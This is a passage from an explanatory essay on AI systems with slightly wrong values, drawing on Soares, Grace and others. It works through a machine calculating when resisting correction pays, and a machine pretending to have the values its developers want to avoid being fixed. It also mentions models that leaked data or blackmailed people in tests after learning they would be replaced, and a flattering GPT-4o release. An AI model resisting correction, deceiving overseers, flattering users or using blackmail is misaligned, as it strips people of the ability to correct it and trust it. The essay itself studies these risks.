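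The threshold depends on how many resources each imitation requires. If better technology reduced that to 0.001 units, the machine could make a million imitations, and valuing each at more than 0.01 per cent of a person would change its decision. An error that did no harm for years could therefore become disastrous without any change in the machine's values.

Imitations can replace people in this example because the machine adds up the value of each, whereas pleasure could not replace variety in the earlier example because the machine's goal required some of both. How much harm an error does therefore depends on both its size and which things the machine treats as substitutes.

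If the designers forbid imitations, Soares expects the machine to find the next easiest way to get a high score, such as drugging people until they look happy. If they forbid drugs as well, it might stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains directly. Each new rule blocks one way of pursuing the wrong goal but doesn't change the goal. Hibbard acknowledged the same kind of flaw in his goal, which included people's satisfaction but not whether the machine had altered them to get it.

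### Three reasons the error might not be disastrous

Grace points out that people's values differ even after careful thought. A future shaped by a machine whose values fell within that range might be no worse than one shaped by other people. She adds that most selfish people behave acceptably because it is in their interest. Some machines with imperfect values might do the same, though very capable ones are probably less likely to. A machine that cares only about the near future also has little reason to gather power, just as someone playing a timed chess game has no reason to save up for chess lessons.

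This is reassuring about a machine that values satisfaction slightly more than joy, which is one of Grace's examples. It is less reassuring about a machine that counts imitations as people, because hardly anyone's values include that, even if the numerical error is small. Grace also makes an exception for a machine that understands its situation and pretends to have the values its developers want, since its real values could be almost anything.

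The argument about extremes also assumes a machine that looks for the best option, but designers could build one that doesn't. Soares calls such limited optimisation promising but doesn't pursue it. In one design, the machine considers plans that a person might propose and picks at random from the highest-scoring tenth. If one in 1,000 of those plans is disastrous, the machine picks a disastrous one at most 1 per cent of the time, even if every disaster gets a top score. However, it will usually miss the best plan, and a 1 per cent risk is still high for a machine that makes many important decisions.

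Grace thinks businesses might prefer limited systems anyway. Employers often favour staff who follow the rules over those who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways, and a system that caused serious side effects would be a poor product. In 2022 she imagined that most demand might be for systems that transform text or images rather than try to bring about outcomes. That now looks less likely, because companies have since used many language models as agents, but an agent can still follow familiar procedures without searching for the most extreme way to reach its goal.

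Finally, people can correct a machine that goes wrong. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and a little further training has often reversed emergent misalignment. Hibbard was relying on continued correction when he gave up on settling in advance how the machine would recognize happiness.

Soares worries that a machine might prevent the correction, much as Yudkowsky's machine refused to let its programmers delete one of its goals. In the example, a machine that values each imitation at 1.1 per cent of a person gets 110 if it keeps its values and 100 if it lets people correct them. If it would get nothing after a failed attempt to resist, resisting is worthwhile only when the chance of failure is below about 9 per cent. With the cheaper imitations, it gets 11,000 if it keeps its values, so resisting is worthwhile even with a 99 per cent chance of failure.

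A weak machine of this kind would therefore often accept correction, and a more capable one might not. A commenter on *Magical Categories* argued that a machine that cared only about smiles, and understood its position, would gain far more from persuading its programmers that it was safe than from the few smiles it could produce by pleasing them. Its good behaviour while it was weak would then be little evidence of its values.

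Soares wrote in 2015 that nobody had a complete design for a machine that would reliably accept correction. Current language models don't calculate their interests as neatly as the machine in the example, but some leaked data or blackmailed people in tests after reading that they were about to be replaced. Developers could still retrain those models because the tests had revealed the problem and the models had no real power to prevent it.
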